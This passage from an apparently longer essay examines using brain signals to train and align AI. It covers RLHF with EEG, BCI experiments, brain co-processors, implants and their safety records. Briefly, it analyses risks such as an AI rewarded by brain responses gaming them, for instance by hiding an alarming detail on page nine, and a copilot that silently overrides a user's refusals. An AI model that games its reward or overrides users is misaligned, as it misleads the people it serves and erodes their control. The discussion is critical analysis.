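Researchers would then have to repeat all of these tests as the AI became more capable. McConaghy's proposal relies on the person's corrections, which work best at the beginning, when she can understand everything the AI does. A device that passed when the AI was as capable as she was might fail when it was ten times as capable and she could no longer tell a good plan from one that only looked good.

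## Using brain signals to train AI systems, from 2016

McConaghy's plan for growing an AI as an extension of one person depends on that person correcting it every day. Developers already train AI systems on people's corrections, mostly ratings. Some researchers think brain signals would give AI a fuller record of what people want. People could then keep AI working toward their goals without merging with it.

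In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), many reward models assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

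P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and when answer A scores one point higher, the chance that they prefer it is 73 per cent. A comparison records which answer the person preferred, but not why or how sure they were. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that ratings are also costly, slow and inconsistent.

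Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests recording the raters' brain activity while they work. In his simplest version, training would maximise

r + αB − βD

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *B* is a number derived from brain activity that reflects how much the rater values the answer, and *D* measures how far the AI has moved from its starting version. The weights α and β set how much *B* and *D* count. An AI produces far more answers in training than people can read, so another model would have to predict *B* for most of them. Donoso also suggests weighting each rating by the rater's confidence, as measured from brain activity. He wants brain data to supplement ratings, and expects that adding scalp recording (EEG) to a rating session would cost little. He works for a neurotechnology company, and his paper is purely theoretical.

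### A cursor that learned without commands

A passive BCI monitors people's mental state while they do a task, without their having to send it commands. It can detect signals such as the error-related potential, a brief change in the EEG after a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's.

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) used responses of this kind to steer a cursor. Participants watched the cursor jump between neighbouring points on a grid, with a target in one corner. During 600 random jumps, the team trained a classifier for each person to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps in roughly the opposite direction. The classifier used the EEG from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each jump. The useful activity came mostly from the medial prefrontal cortex,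 near the midline at the front of the brain.

Of the 19 participants, 16 went on to a second stage, in which the classifier's output changed how the cursor moved. Whenever the classifier labeled a jump correct, the cursor became more likely to go in that direction again. The team compared this cursor with one that moved at random and with a simulated one that received perfect feedback.

| Grid | Median jumps to target, random | With brain signals | With perfect feedback |
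|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 points | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 points | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The participants did not know they were influencing the cursor, so this is good evidence that a machine can learn from responses people don't mean to send. The responses also grew steadily with the size of the error, which suggests they could convey more than a yes or no.

But the team had asked the participants to judge every jump and record the verdict by pressing a key, rather than just watch. The key presses had no effect on the cursor, though it would probably have learned at least as well from them as from the brain signals. The judgements were also very easy, because everyone could see the target.

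### Robots and image generators

Researchers have since used error-related potentials as a reward for learning agents, at first mainly in navigation and simple movement. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) applies the method to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm carries an object past obstacles. The arm normally received a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, which gave it little guidance during the task. The team added a reward of α(0.5 − *p*) for each action, where *p* is a decoder's estimated probability that a person would see the action as a mistake.

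Using EEG from 12 people raised the arm's success rate from 22 to 37 per cent when α was 0.3, but success fell to 14 per cent when α was 0.5. The standard deviations were around 40 percentage points, so the size of any benefit is very uncertain.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a related master's thesis, reports decoders that were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people. Late in training, the robot arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with brain signals and in none without them. A detailed, hand-designed reward did better, at 54 per cent. This time a weight of 0.7 worked best, so there is no obvious rule for how much the brain signal should count.

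In both studies, the EEG came from an existing data set recorded while people watched a different robot, so it contained no reactions to the simulated arm's movements. Any connection between the EEG and those movements had to come from how the software paired them. The results suggest that an agent can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but they don't show that it can learn what an observer wants.

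Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, studied a system closer to those people use every day. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The team asked for every rating twice and dropped the images where a person's two ratings differed, which made decoding easier by removing the cases in which people were least sure what they wanted.

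The team then connected the decoder to several image generators. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the request, and the generator tried again. The share of GPT-4o images that satisfied users rose from 65 to 92 per cent. However, the main comparison was with the first image, not with the same number of retries without EEG. If every new image had a 65 per cent chance of success, a user who could ask for a second one would be satisfied 88 per cent of the time. The EEG also showed only that something was wrong, so the language model had to work out what. The system changed the requests but did not retrain the generators.

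### Robert Long's proposals and the 2023 workshop

Before these experiments, Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* set out three uses for neural data in alignment. Most of the ideas came from Long's conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

One use would be to train a model to predict a person's brain activity as well as her sentences, in the hope that it would think about the sentences as she does. Donoso has a similar idea for reasoning, in which signs of doubt in the brain would mark a step as unreliable. He notes that brain recordings are short, while people may work on a hard problem for days.

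Long also suggested using brain data to get more detailed signals of human approval. In a safety method called debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and developers train them on the verdict. Brain data might show how the judge reacted to each argument. One commenter imagined separate scores for approval, humour, disgust and so on, since people can't report on 15 feelings at once. The commenter also warned that some of the relevant brain areas are too deep to record easily, and wondered whether skin conductance or facial expressions would work better.

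The third use is value learning, or inferring a person's goals from evidence. The same behaviour often fits several goals. When the water-company engineer cancels a repair, she may want to save money or may doubt that the repair will last, and her brain activity might help show which. Long said little more about how this would work, because it depends on how the brain represents value.

Hubinger asked how much meaningful data a person with a BCI would produce in half an hour, compared with someone typing. Zhang and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison. By the formula used earlier for linked brains, a yes-or-no signal that is right 81 per cent of the time carries about 0.29 bits, while the button press it predicts carries one bit. Brain data could still be worth having if a device collected it continuously, or if it contained something that people couldn't report.

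In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to compare ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists six:

- extracting human knowledge with BCIs
- enhancing people
- studying how people form values
- combining human and AI thinking, known as cyborgism
- whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer
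- using BCIs to create a reward signal

Participants imagined getting the reward signal by measuring the well-being of much of humanity with cheap devices, or by letting an AI test people's reactions to actions it was considering.

In the participants' rankings, the approaches likely to help most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. The exception was cyborgism, which they rated as slow and difficult without expecting a large benefit. These were quick judgements by small groups, and nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers did that ranking. Like niplav, the participants worried that the technology might improve AI's capabilities more than its safety.

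One reader of the workshop report thought a crude signal of fear or disgust from many people might be more trustworthy than ratings from another AI, which developers increasingly use in place of human ratings. The reader added that existing equipment would be enough to test this.

### Could passive BCIs solve alignment?

Thorsten Zander, who co-led the cursor experiment, made a much stronger claim in The Existential Hope Podcast's *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* (2026). He called his current work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", according to Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*. He thinks continuous neural feedback could train AI much better than ratings do. Zander has a commercial interest in this claim because he co-founded Zander Labs, which develops passive BCIs. He doesn't claim that the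 devices read thoughts, and Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* distinguishes what they detect from a person's inner monologue.

None of the robot and image experiments trained an AI on people's live brain signals and compared it with one trained on the same people's ratings, so they don't show whether brain signals work better. Developers could make this comparison with a language model. They would also need a version trained on ratings plus something easy to collect, such as how long each person hesitated, to see whether that worked as well as brain signals. The raters could then judge all the models' work a week later, after checking the facts.

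The delay would matter because a response within half a second involves little deliberation. Zander and colleagues count this as an advantage, since conscious interpretation takes effort and brings in other considerations. The lack of deliberation matters little when the task is moving a cursor on a grid. But suppose one of the engineer's agents proposes cutting off the water to a hospital wing at noon. She is alarmed, then reads on and learns that the wing is empty. The next plan leaves out the backup pump, but it looks routine and she feels no alarm. An agent trained on her first reactions would learn to avoid the good plan and repeat the bad one.

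Error-related responses also depend on what people expect. Zander and colleagues interpret their signal as part of the brain's constant comparison of predictions with events. They suppose that participants expected the cursor to move toward the target, which was also where it was supposed to go. At work, what people expect often differs from what they want. A good repair that the engineer hadn't thought of might produce the same response as a mistake, and an agent she had come to distrust might no longer surprise her when it failed. Training on such a signal could teach agents to do what people expect even when people would prefer something else.

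A brain signal also can't contain a correct judgement that the person never made. Suppose the engineer can tell a sound plan from a faulty one 70 per cent of the time, and a decoder reads her verdict correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the decoded verdict is right when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The engineer would do better to press a button, which would be right 70 per cent of the time. Even a perfect decoder of her verdict would only be as accurate as the button. This is a serious problem for Zander's claim, because alignment becomes hardest when AI does work that people can't evaluate. Donoso's idea of measuring confidence might help a little. If the engineer's brain signals showed doubt about a plan she had approved, the company could give her rating less weight or ask a colleague to review the plan, but this would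 not help when she was confident and wrong.

Like a co-processor rewarded for its user's approval, an AI rewarded for a brain response may learn to produce the response without doing good work, for example by putting the alarming detail on page nine. Since a model would predict the response to most answers, the AI could also exploit that model's mistakes. In Donoso's formula, a larger β would limit both problems by keeping the AI close to its starting version, but it would also limit useful learning. The robot experiment offers a harmless parallel, since an agent can also avoid an observer's objections by attempting very little. At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions on average but completed the fewest tasks, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it had become too cautious.

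Ratings have the same weakness, because people can be flattered into giving high ones. But the engineer can refuse to rate a plan, or change her rating when the pipe bursts, whereas she can withhold an automatic response only by taking off the cap. In 2016, Zander and colleagues imagined an electronic book that changes its story to suit the reader's feelings without the reader knowing, and warned that such systems could have an agenda of their own and undermine informed consent. In 2026, Zander suggested that social networks might use unconscious reactions to manipulate people, and doubted that regulation alone would prevent it.

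The company could reduce the danger by using the brain signal only to trigger a question. If the engineer's EEG suggested doubt about step four of a plan, a message on her screen could prompt her to look at it again, and the company would train its agents only on her answer. This would lose much of the speed and ease that make passive BCIs attractive, but she would know what she was teaching the agents and could change her mind before they learned it.

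## AI co-processors and the interfaces they run on, from 2019

An AI co-processor would write to the brain as well as read from it, whereas passive BCIs only read. It would therefore come closer to the merge that Musk and Altman have in mind. In a 2018 paper, published in a journal in 2019, Rajesh Rao at the University of Washington described how such a device might learn.

### How a co-processor learns

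Rao's main example is a stroke patient who intends to reach for something but can't move her hand to it. Electrodes record activity, X, in brain areas that the stroke spared. The co-processor network turns X into a stimulation pattern, Y, and can also use data from a camera or another sensor. The stimulation produces a movement, Z, which misses the target by an error, E.

To reduce the error, the training software has to work out how a small change in each of the network's weights, θ, would affect it. By the chain rule of calculus, that effect is the product of three others:

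∂E/∂θ = ∂E/∂Z × ∂Z/∂Y × ∂Y/∂θ

The first factor, how the error changes with the movement, follows from the size and direction of the miss. A computer can exactly calculate the last factor, how the stimulation changes with the weights. The middle factor, how the movement changes with the stimulation, depends on the patient's neurons, for which nobody has equations. Rao's second network, the emulator, estimates this factor from earlier trials.

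Suppose the emulator has learned that one more unit of current at a certain electrode moves the hand two centimetres to the right. If the hand stops four centimetres too far to the left, training adjusts the co-processor towards delivering two more units when similar brain activity recurs. The emulator's weights stay fixed, because training could otherwise reduce the error by changing the emulator's prediction instead of the stimulation.

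If the emulator mispredicts the effect of stimulation through an electrode, the co-processor will learn stimulation that works on the emulator but not on the patient, much as an AI can learn to exploit a faulty reward model.

Rao also expected the device to change the brain. When one group of neurons repeatedly fires just before another, the connection between them tends to grow stronger. A co-processor that repeatedly paired activity in one area with stimulation in another might therefore build up a natural pathway, and the patient might eventually no longer need the device. Rao's list of possible uses ends with adding to the brain's knowledge and skills. *Brain Co-Processors* (Rao, 2020) again presents restoring and augmenting brain function as uses of the same kind of device.

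### Tests in simulation, animals and people

*Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* reports the fullest test of the design, which used a simulated brain. The simulation modelled the brain's grasping areas as three linked networks of 100 artificial neurons each, which other researchers had fitted to data from monkeys. The team damaged the model in several ways and trained a co-processor to compensate. The simulated movements recovered 75 to 90 per cent of the way towards healthy function, and the co-processor kept adapting as the model changed. But 300 artificial neurons are far simpler than a brain, and another artificial network may emulate them more easily than it could emulate living tissue.

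*Coprocessor Actor Critic* (2024) tries to reduce the trial and error a patient would have to go through. Its software first learns which actions accomplish a task, then learns which stimulation produces those actions. This method, too, has only worked on a simulated brain injury.

Simpler devices have linked parts of living brains for years. In a 2006 experiment that Rao describes, a device detected each spike at one site in a monkey's motor cortex and stimulated a second site a few milliseconds later. After two days, the output of the first site had come to resemble that of the second, as if the connection from the first to the second had strengthened. Another team used a similar link to improve reaching and grasping in rats with brain injuries. Both devices delivered one pulse for each spike, a fixed rule that involved no learning by the device.

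In *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* (2025), Mishler, Yun and colleagues connected a few neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys to a small artificial network. Two spikes within about 13 milliseconds of each other could make an artificial neuron fire, which sent a pulse of current back to the cortex. The loop changed the monkeys' neural activity in ways that a model could predict, but the researchers did not train the network, and the monkeys performed no task beyond drinking a smoothie. *A Bidirectional Neural Interface With Direct On-Device Neuromorphic Decoding for Closed-Loop Optogenetics* reports a wireless device that decodes activity in a rodent's motor cortex and triggers stimulation elsewhere in its brain without an outside computer.

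Rao's design also needs an accurate emulator, and Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, worked on that part. They used recordings from 40 sessions with two macaques whose neurons carried a gene that made them respond to light. From 20 milliseconds of activity, their model forecasts the next 164 milliseconds at each electrode, including the effect of light pulses:

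ŷ(t) = x + w₁b₁(t) + w₂b₂(t) + …

Here *x* is the last reading at that electrode, the curves *b* are typical shapes of response, and the weights *w* depend on the recent activity at all the electrodes. The predicted effect of the same pulse can therefore change from moment to moment. The model needed less than 20 minutes of recording and five minutes of training, and made each forecast in under 0.2 milliseconds.

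With less data, the model often failed. Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, found that in 16 of the 40 sessions, the forecasts explained less than 5 per cent of the variation after 1,000 calibration trials. Pretraining the model on other sessions cut these failures to one. This is progress, but the group has so far used the forecasts to control stimulation only in simulations, and says a clinical co-processor would need significant improvements.

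The closest human case involved a 27-year-old man who lost his sight after a brain injury and received a 96-channel implant in his visual cortex in 2024. UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* describes how researchers trained a neural network to predict his cortex's response to stimulation, based on its activity just beforehand. They then searched for stimulation that would produce a chosen response. The paper, *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, also describes a second network that learned to generate the stimulation directly, fast enough for real-time use. Both methods outperformed conventional ones and used less current.

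This is close to Rao's pair of networks, but the researchers chose the target patterns, so the device was not carrying out anything the man intended. Other people have implants that record and stimulate for medical reasons. One commercial device detects the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the place where it began. UW Medicine's *Implant may help brain rewire after stroke* reports the first human use of an implant made by the German company CorTec. None of these is the complete co-processor Rao described.

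### Speech, cursors and typing

Reading from the brain has advanced much further than writing to it. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people, at 62 words per minute. About one word in four was wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reached about 97 per cent word accuracy for a man with ALS.

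These results came mostly from sessions that researchers attended. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 per minute and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of them right. In everyday use, he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

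This is the strongest evidence so far that an implant can be useful every day. The implant restores an ability the man had lost, but at a speed well below ordinary conversation. His accuracy might also be lower for less predictable material. If the water-company engineer dictated a list of part numbers, the decoder's language model would have little basis for predicting them.

In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues studied inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, in four people with implants in the motor cortex. Inner speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. Using a 125,000-word vocabulary, the team correctly decoded at best about 74 per cent of the words in imagined sentences. Using inner speech could spare patients the effort of trying to move muscles that barely respond.

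The team also found that a decoder could pick up words a person had not meant to communicate. When participants counted shapes on a screen, number words appeared in the decoder's output. Decoding attempted speech from motor areas therefore protects private thought less than it might seem. The researchers tested two safeguards. In one, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence and respond only to attempted speech. In the other, the decoder stayed locked until the person silently said an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. Both protect against accidental disclosure, but a company that controlled the software could presumably remove them.

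Cursor control has also improved. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025), one paralysed participant moved virtual fingers to 76 targets a minute and used the same signals to fly a virtual quadcopter.

In figures collected by Tesla Mag (2026), Neuralink reports that it had 21 participants by January 2026. It says that several of them controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, which it gives as the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. It also says that participants typed up to 40 words per minute by assigning letters to imagined finger movements.

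The usual formula for tasks in which people click on one square of a grid is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for about 9.8 bits, so ten bits per second means roughly one correct click a second. If Neuralink's figures are right, some paralysed people can now use a cursor about as well as other people use a mouse, which is impressive. But Musk's argument for a merge requires output much faster than that of a healthy hand or voice. On 30 October 2026, he predicted that Neuralink's implant would overtake the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. The company has not published a date or a target figure to go with this.

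### How much of the work an AI copilot does

An AI copilot helps turn a weak or noisy brain signal into a completed action. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested copilots with three healthy people and one person with paraplegia, all wearing EEG caps, which require no surgery. The participants steered a cursor to eight targets. In another task, described in UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a participant used a robotic arm to move four blocks.

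The decoder used a neural network to find patterns in the EEG and a Kalman filter to convert them into movement. According to the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, the copilot inferred the person's goal from the decoder's current output, video of the robotic arm, the nature of the task and the person's earlier commands.

The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that healthy participants reached targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot as without it, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. That participant could not complete the arm task without the copilot, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with it.

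These gains come from comparing brain signals plus AI with brain signals alone, so they don't show how much the brain signals still contributed. In the arm task, they probably contributed the choice of block and destination, since the team picked both at random and the copilot could not have predicted them. The camera and software could take over much of the reaching and grasping. In the cursor task, the person also had to indicate one of eight targets, but a copilot that has the targets' locations can straighten the path and stop the cursor in the right place. A direct test would add a third condition in which the same copilot received noise instead of the person's EEG.

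The distinction matters more when the AI can predict what a person will probably want. Suppose the engineer approves 95 per cent of her agents' orders, and a decoder reads her verdict correctly 81 per cent of the time, like the one in the image experiment. When the decoder reads "reject", the probability that she really means it is

(0.05 × 0.81) / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.19) ≈ 0.18

A copilot that always chose the likelier answer would therefore approve the order anyway. It would match her wishes 95 per cent of the time, much more often than the decoder alone, but it would never act on her refusals and would be just as accurate with the cap switched off.

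*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that better performance can hide a loss of user control. It recommends that studies report both the decoder's accuracy and the assistance policy, including when the system acts by itself, when it asks for confirmation and when it returns control to the user. For the engineer, the most useful figure would be the share of her refusals that took effect. Such figures would not settle who is the author of an assisted action, but that question cannot be answered without them.

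### Touch, spots of light and the difficulty of writing words

Researchers can most reliably produce sensations of touch and spots of light, because the brain areas for these are laid out like maps. Neighbouring points on the skin, or in the visual field, mostly correspond to neighbouring points in the cortex. Stimulating a point on the hand's map can therefore produce a feeling in a particular finger. In the experiment by Flesher's team, the patient gripped objects more successfully with this feedback than with sight alone.

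Stimulation can also carry a learned code. In another experiment that Rao describes, monkeys explored virtual objects that looked identical but triggered pulses at different frequencies. They learned to pick the rewarded object within a second or less. They could identify it from the pulses only because training had given each frequency a meaning.

*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had a 96-electrode implant for six months. Stimulation through 88 of the electrodes made her see spots of light, called phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate phosphenes. After training, she recognised several letters, including I, L and C.

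More electrodes will not necessarily add up to a picture the way more pixels do on a screen, because electrodes interact and the same stimulation can have different effects at different times. In the experiment with the blind man, the activity recorded after stimulation was a better predictor of what he reported seeing than the stimulation settings were. Cells in early visual areas also respond to particular small features, such as a bar at one angle, and an electrode excites many cells that respond to different features at once. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024) describes a model that reproduced what people had reported in many earlier studies. The model suggests that the organisation of the visual cortex will limit the quality of artificial vision for the foreseeable future.

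People with visual implants learn to interpret what they see. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* reports that users of two retinal implants described "flickering lights" and built a personal "lexicon of flashes" using memory, touch and hearing.

Stimulating areas that process whole objects might work better. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tried this in two macaques that had to match pictures. They built a neural network whose artificial neurons lay on a sheet, as in the cortex, and used 4,000 images to line it up with each monkey's electrodes. Then they tested stimulation on the network and tried the most promising options in the animals. The predicted and actual changes in the monkeys' choices were moderately correlated (0.53), although the model overestimated the effect. In a second experiment, stimulation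 significantly shifted one monkey's choices in the intended direction, but the other monkey could not take part because the signals from its implant had become too poor.

This shows that stimulation can bias how an animal judges a picture it is already looking at, but not that researchers can make it see a picture of their choosing. It is also a small example of a device changing a choice, which is what worries some people about co-processors.

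Words and ideas are harder still. No known map shows where a surgeon could find "valve" or "unless", and the activity that represents a meaning probably involves many areas and differs between people, as it did in the memory trials. Success would also be harder to measure. Researchers can measure how far a reaching movement misses its target, but for an idea they would have only the person's description of what came to mind.

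Stimulation may also be limited in which patterns of activity it can produce. In the blind man's visual cortex, the responses it could evoke stayed within the few dimensions along which activity there already tended to vary. That result comes from one person and one small area of cortex. If it holds more widely, a device might be able to prompt activity that is natural for a brain but not impose arbitrary new content.

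The engineer could still receive words through a code, perhaps by learning to read letters from taps on her fingertips, as people learn Morse code. But she would have to read the message and work out what it meant, just as she does with a screen, and the screen is faster.

### Chips, ultrasound and grafted neurons

Several companies and universities are trying to reach more of the brain, some with a thin film or chip that lies on its surface. Çıtak (2025), in *Precision Neuroscience proves you do not need to drill holes*, reports on the first patients with Precision Neuroscience's array, which can record and stimulate without penetrating the tissue. A newer implant called BISC puts its electronics and 65,536 electrodes on a single chip, and 1,024 of the electrodes can record at once. Stanford Bio-X (2025) describes it as roughly as thick as a human hair, and Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips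 on the Brain* calls it orders of magnitude faster and smaller than existing devices.

Ultrasound can cover a larger volume, but it detects activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow that lag behind the neurons. In 2021, Sumner Norman, who later co-founded Merge Labs, and his colleagues used ultrasound images to predict where monkeys were about to look or reach. A team has since recorded a man's brain activity through an ultrasound-transparent window in his skull. To stimulate neurons with ultrasound, researchers can give them a gene for a protein that responds to it, and have done this to activate the motor cortex of mice. Doing the same in people would require gene therapy across large parts of the brain, which is one of the problems Merge Labs has yet to solve.

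A third approach uses living neurons as the connection. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that researchers grow outside the body and place on the surface of the cortex, where they form connections with the cells below. The grafted neurons glow when active, so a camera can record their signals, and they respond to light, so a lamp can send signals back through them. In Neuralink's experiments, 11 mice learned to control a tone with the activity of their grafts, and as a group they performed better than chance by the third day. Sending signals in was less reliable, as only three of seven mice learned to respond when light activated the grafted cells, and they took 21 days on average.

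Science Corporation, co-founded by former Neuralink president Max Hodak, loaded about 90,000 mouse neurons into a grid of tiny wells. After three weeks, about half the wells still held labelled neurons. Five of nine mice learned to report when light switched the neurons on, according to a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In November 2026, Hodak said he hoped to test a device in a person within 16 months.

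| Approach | How it reads and writes | What it reaches | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating threads (Neuralink) | Fine wires record spikes | Neurons near about 1,000 electrodes; 3,000 planned | 21 people by January 2026, by the company's count |
| Surface films and chips | Electrodes record summed activity and can stimulate | Many neurons at once, rarely single ones | Precision's array in patients; BISC mainly in animals |
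| Ultrasound with engineered proteins | Images of blood flow for reading; sound-sensitive proteins for writing | Large volumes, with thousands of neurons in each point of an image | Reading in monkeys and people; writing with proteins in mice |
| Grafted neurons | A camera or electrodes read the graft; light writes to it | About 90,000 grafted cells at the start; unknown number of the brain's own | Mice |

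Even 90,000 neurons would be about one for every million in a human brain. The number of neurons is also a poor measure of how much information the graft can carry, because researchers do not control which brain cells each grafted neuron connects to, and the mice only had to report whether the light was on, which is one bit. These devices might eventually carry far more, but so far engineers have increased the number of contacts much faster than anyone has learned what to send through them.

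### Reasoning in healthy people

Nobody has shown that any of these devices improves reasoning in a healthy person, and none of the experiments tested this. The healthy participants in the UCLA study used a cap to do something they could already do by hand. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* predicts that neural interfaces will be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade, but it concentrates on patients who cannot speak or move, or whose disorders do not respond to other treatment.

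Rao's method would be hard to apply to reasoning, partly because it needs many examples. In the macaque experiments, a new pair of pulses came every fifth of a second, so 1,000 trials took less than four minutes. If each trial were a problem that took a person five minutes to solve, 1,000 trials would take about 83 hours. The person would also get better with practice, so the emulator would be trained on a brain that kept changing.

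The error would also be less informative for reasoning than for movement. When a hand misses a target, the distance and direction of the miss help to correct the stimulation. A wrong answer to a reasoning problem doesn't show which of thousands of steps to change. For real decisions, such as which water main to replace first, people may not know the right answer for years.

A more realistic aim might be to support something that reasoning depends on, such as attention. Attention changes from second to second, so researchers could collect many examples in an afternoon. A device that detected when the engineer's attention slipped and helped restore it would not need any information about pumps. Researchers would still have to show that the device improved her decisions, not just her speed in responding to a light on a screen.

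## Surgery, durability and the step from patients to healthy people, from 2020

An implant that supported the water-company engineer's attention would have to work for years, and somebody would have to be there to repair it. Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people crude vision, lost access to repairs when its maker ran into financial trouble. Strickland and Harris (2022) describe their year-long investigation of the case for the magazine IEEE Spectrum in *How an investigation gave voice to people*.

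### Implants that outlast their makers

More than 350 people worldwide had an Argus II. Its Californian maker, Second Sight, began phasing it out in 2019 and soon came close to collapse, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. By early 2022 the company was hoping to merge with a firm that made no eye implants. Users could no longer get repairs, so one broken wire might permanently end their artificial sight. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business* (2022) quotes an investigation's warning that a defunct implant could also interfere with MRI scans and be painful or expensive to remove.

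An executive at a successor company said in Cosmos' *A glimmer of light* that the results had been successful, but the device cost $150,000 and had too few buyers to make a profit. "Successful" is generous, since Second Sight's own study of 30 patients over 12 years recorded 36 severe adverse events. But he may be right about the business, and if so, a device can work well enough for its users and still lose its maker's support. The philosopher Anders Sandberg compares this to smart-home products that stop working when the manufacturer loses interest, and asks what a company owes people when its device has become part of them.

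Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, faced this problem with a brain implant. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she had had severe epilepsy since the age of three and barely left the house. An experimental implant from NeuroVista could warn her about 15 minutes before a seizure. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes the first alert, which came at the hairdresser and gave her time to get home and into bed. After about three years, NeuroVista ran out of money. Nobody could have helped her if the battery had failed or the wound had become infected, so she had little choice but to have the implant removed. She felt that she had left a part of herself behind.

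People may react differently to a brain implant. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) used interviews from a first-in-human trial of a predictive implant to study both the sense that a device belongs to oneself and the sense that it is alien. A 2025 review, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, describes growing doubt that existing rules cover what removing an implant may do to a person's thinking as well as to their body.

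An implant can also stop helping its user while the maker still supports it. A woman with ALS in Utrecht used a brain-surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault, and she stopped using the implant seven and a half years after the operation.

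### What the safety records count

In BrainGate, the longest-running trial of implanted BCIs, surgeons place one or two penetrating arrays in the motor cortex of paralysed people. Each array has 96 electrodes and connects by wire to a pedestal, a socket that passes through the scalp. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers all 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021. The implants were in place for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years.

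The investigators recorded 342 adverse events and judged 274 of them unrelated to the device. Most of these were problems common among paralysed people, such as pneumonia and pressure sores. The other 68 were related to the device or the surgery. Six of the 68 were serious, and about half were skin problems around the wound or the pedestal. The device caused no deaths or permanent disability, and nobody had to have it removed for safety reasons.

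That works out at two related events per person per year and one serious event every five and a half years. Much of the serious risk comes just after the operation, so an annual average is misleading. Two participants had seizures on the fourth day, and one of them had bled slightly around an array during surgery. Both had earlier brain injuries, and neither had received a full course of preventive medicine, which the protocol now includes. A third participant had stopped taking his blood thinners for the operation and developed a clot in the lungs. All three recovered.

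A fourth case is harder to interpret. More than 18 months after his operation, a man with no history of seizures began having continuous seizures that did not respond to the usual drugs. The seizures started in a different part of the brain from the array, and doctors never found the cause. They left the array in place because removing it might have set off more seizures, and the man later rejoined the research.

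*Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, reports no evidence that the BrainGate devices cause epileptic activity. That may be true of the electrodes, but anyone who gets them also takes on the risks of the operation.

Nobody in the trial had an infection inside the skull. This is encouraging, but 33 person-years is too short a time to rule out a substantial risk. If infections occurred at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

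e^(−33.4λ)

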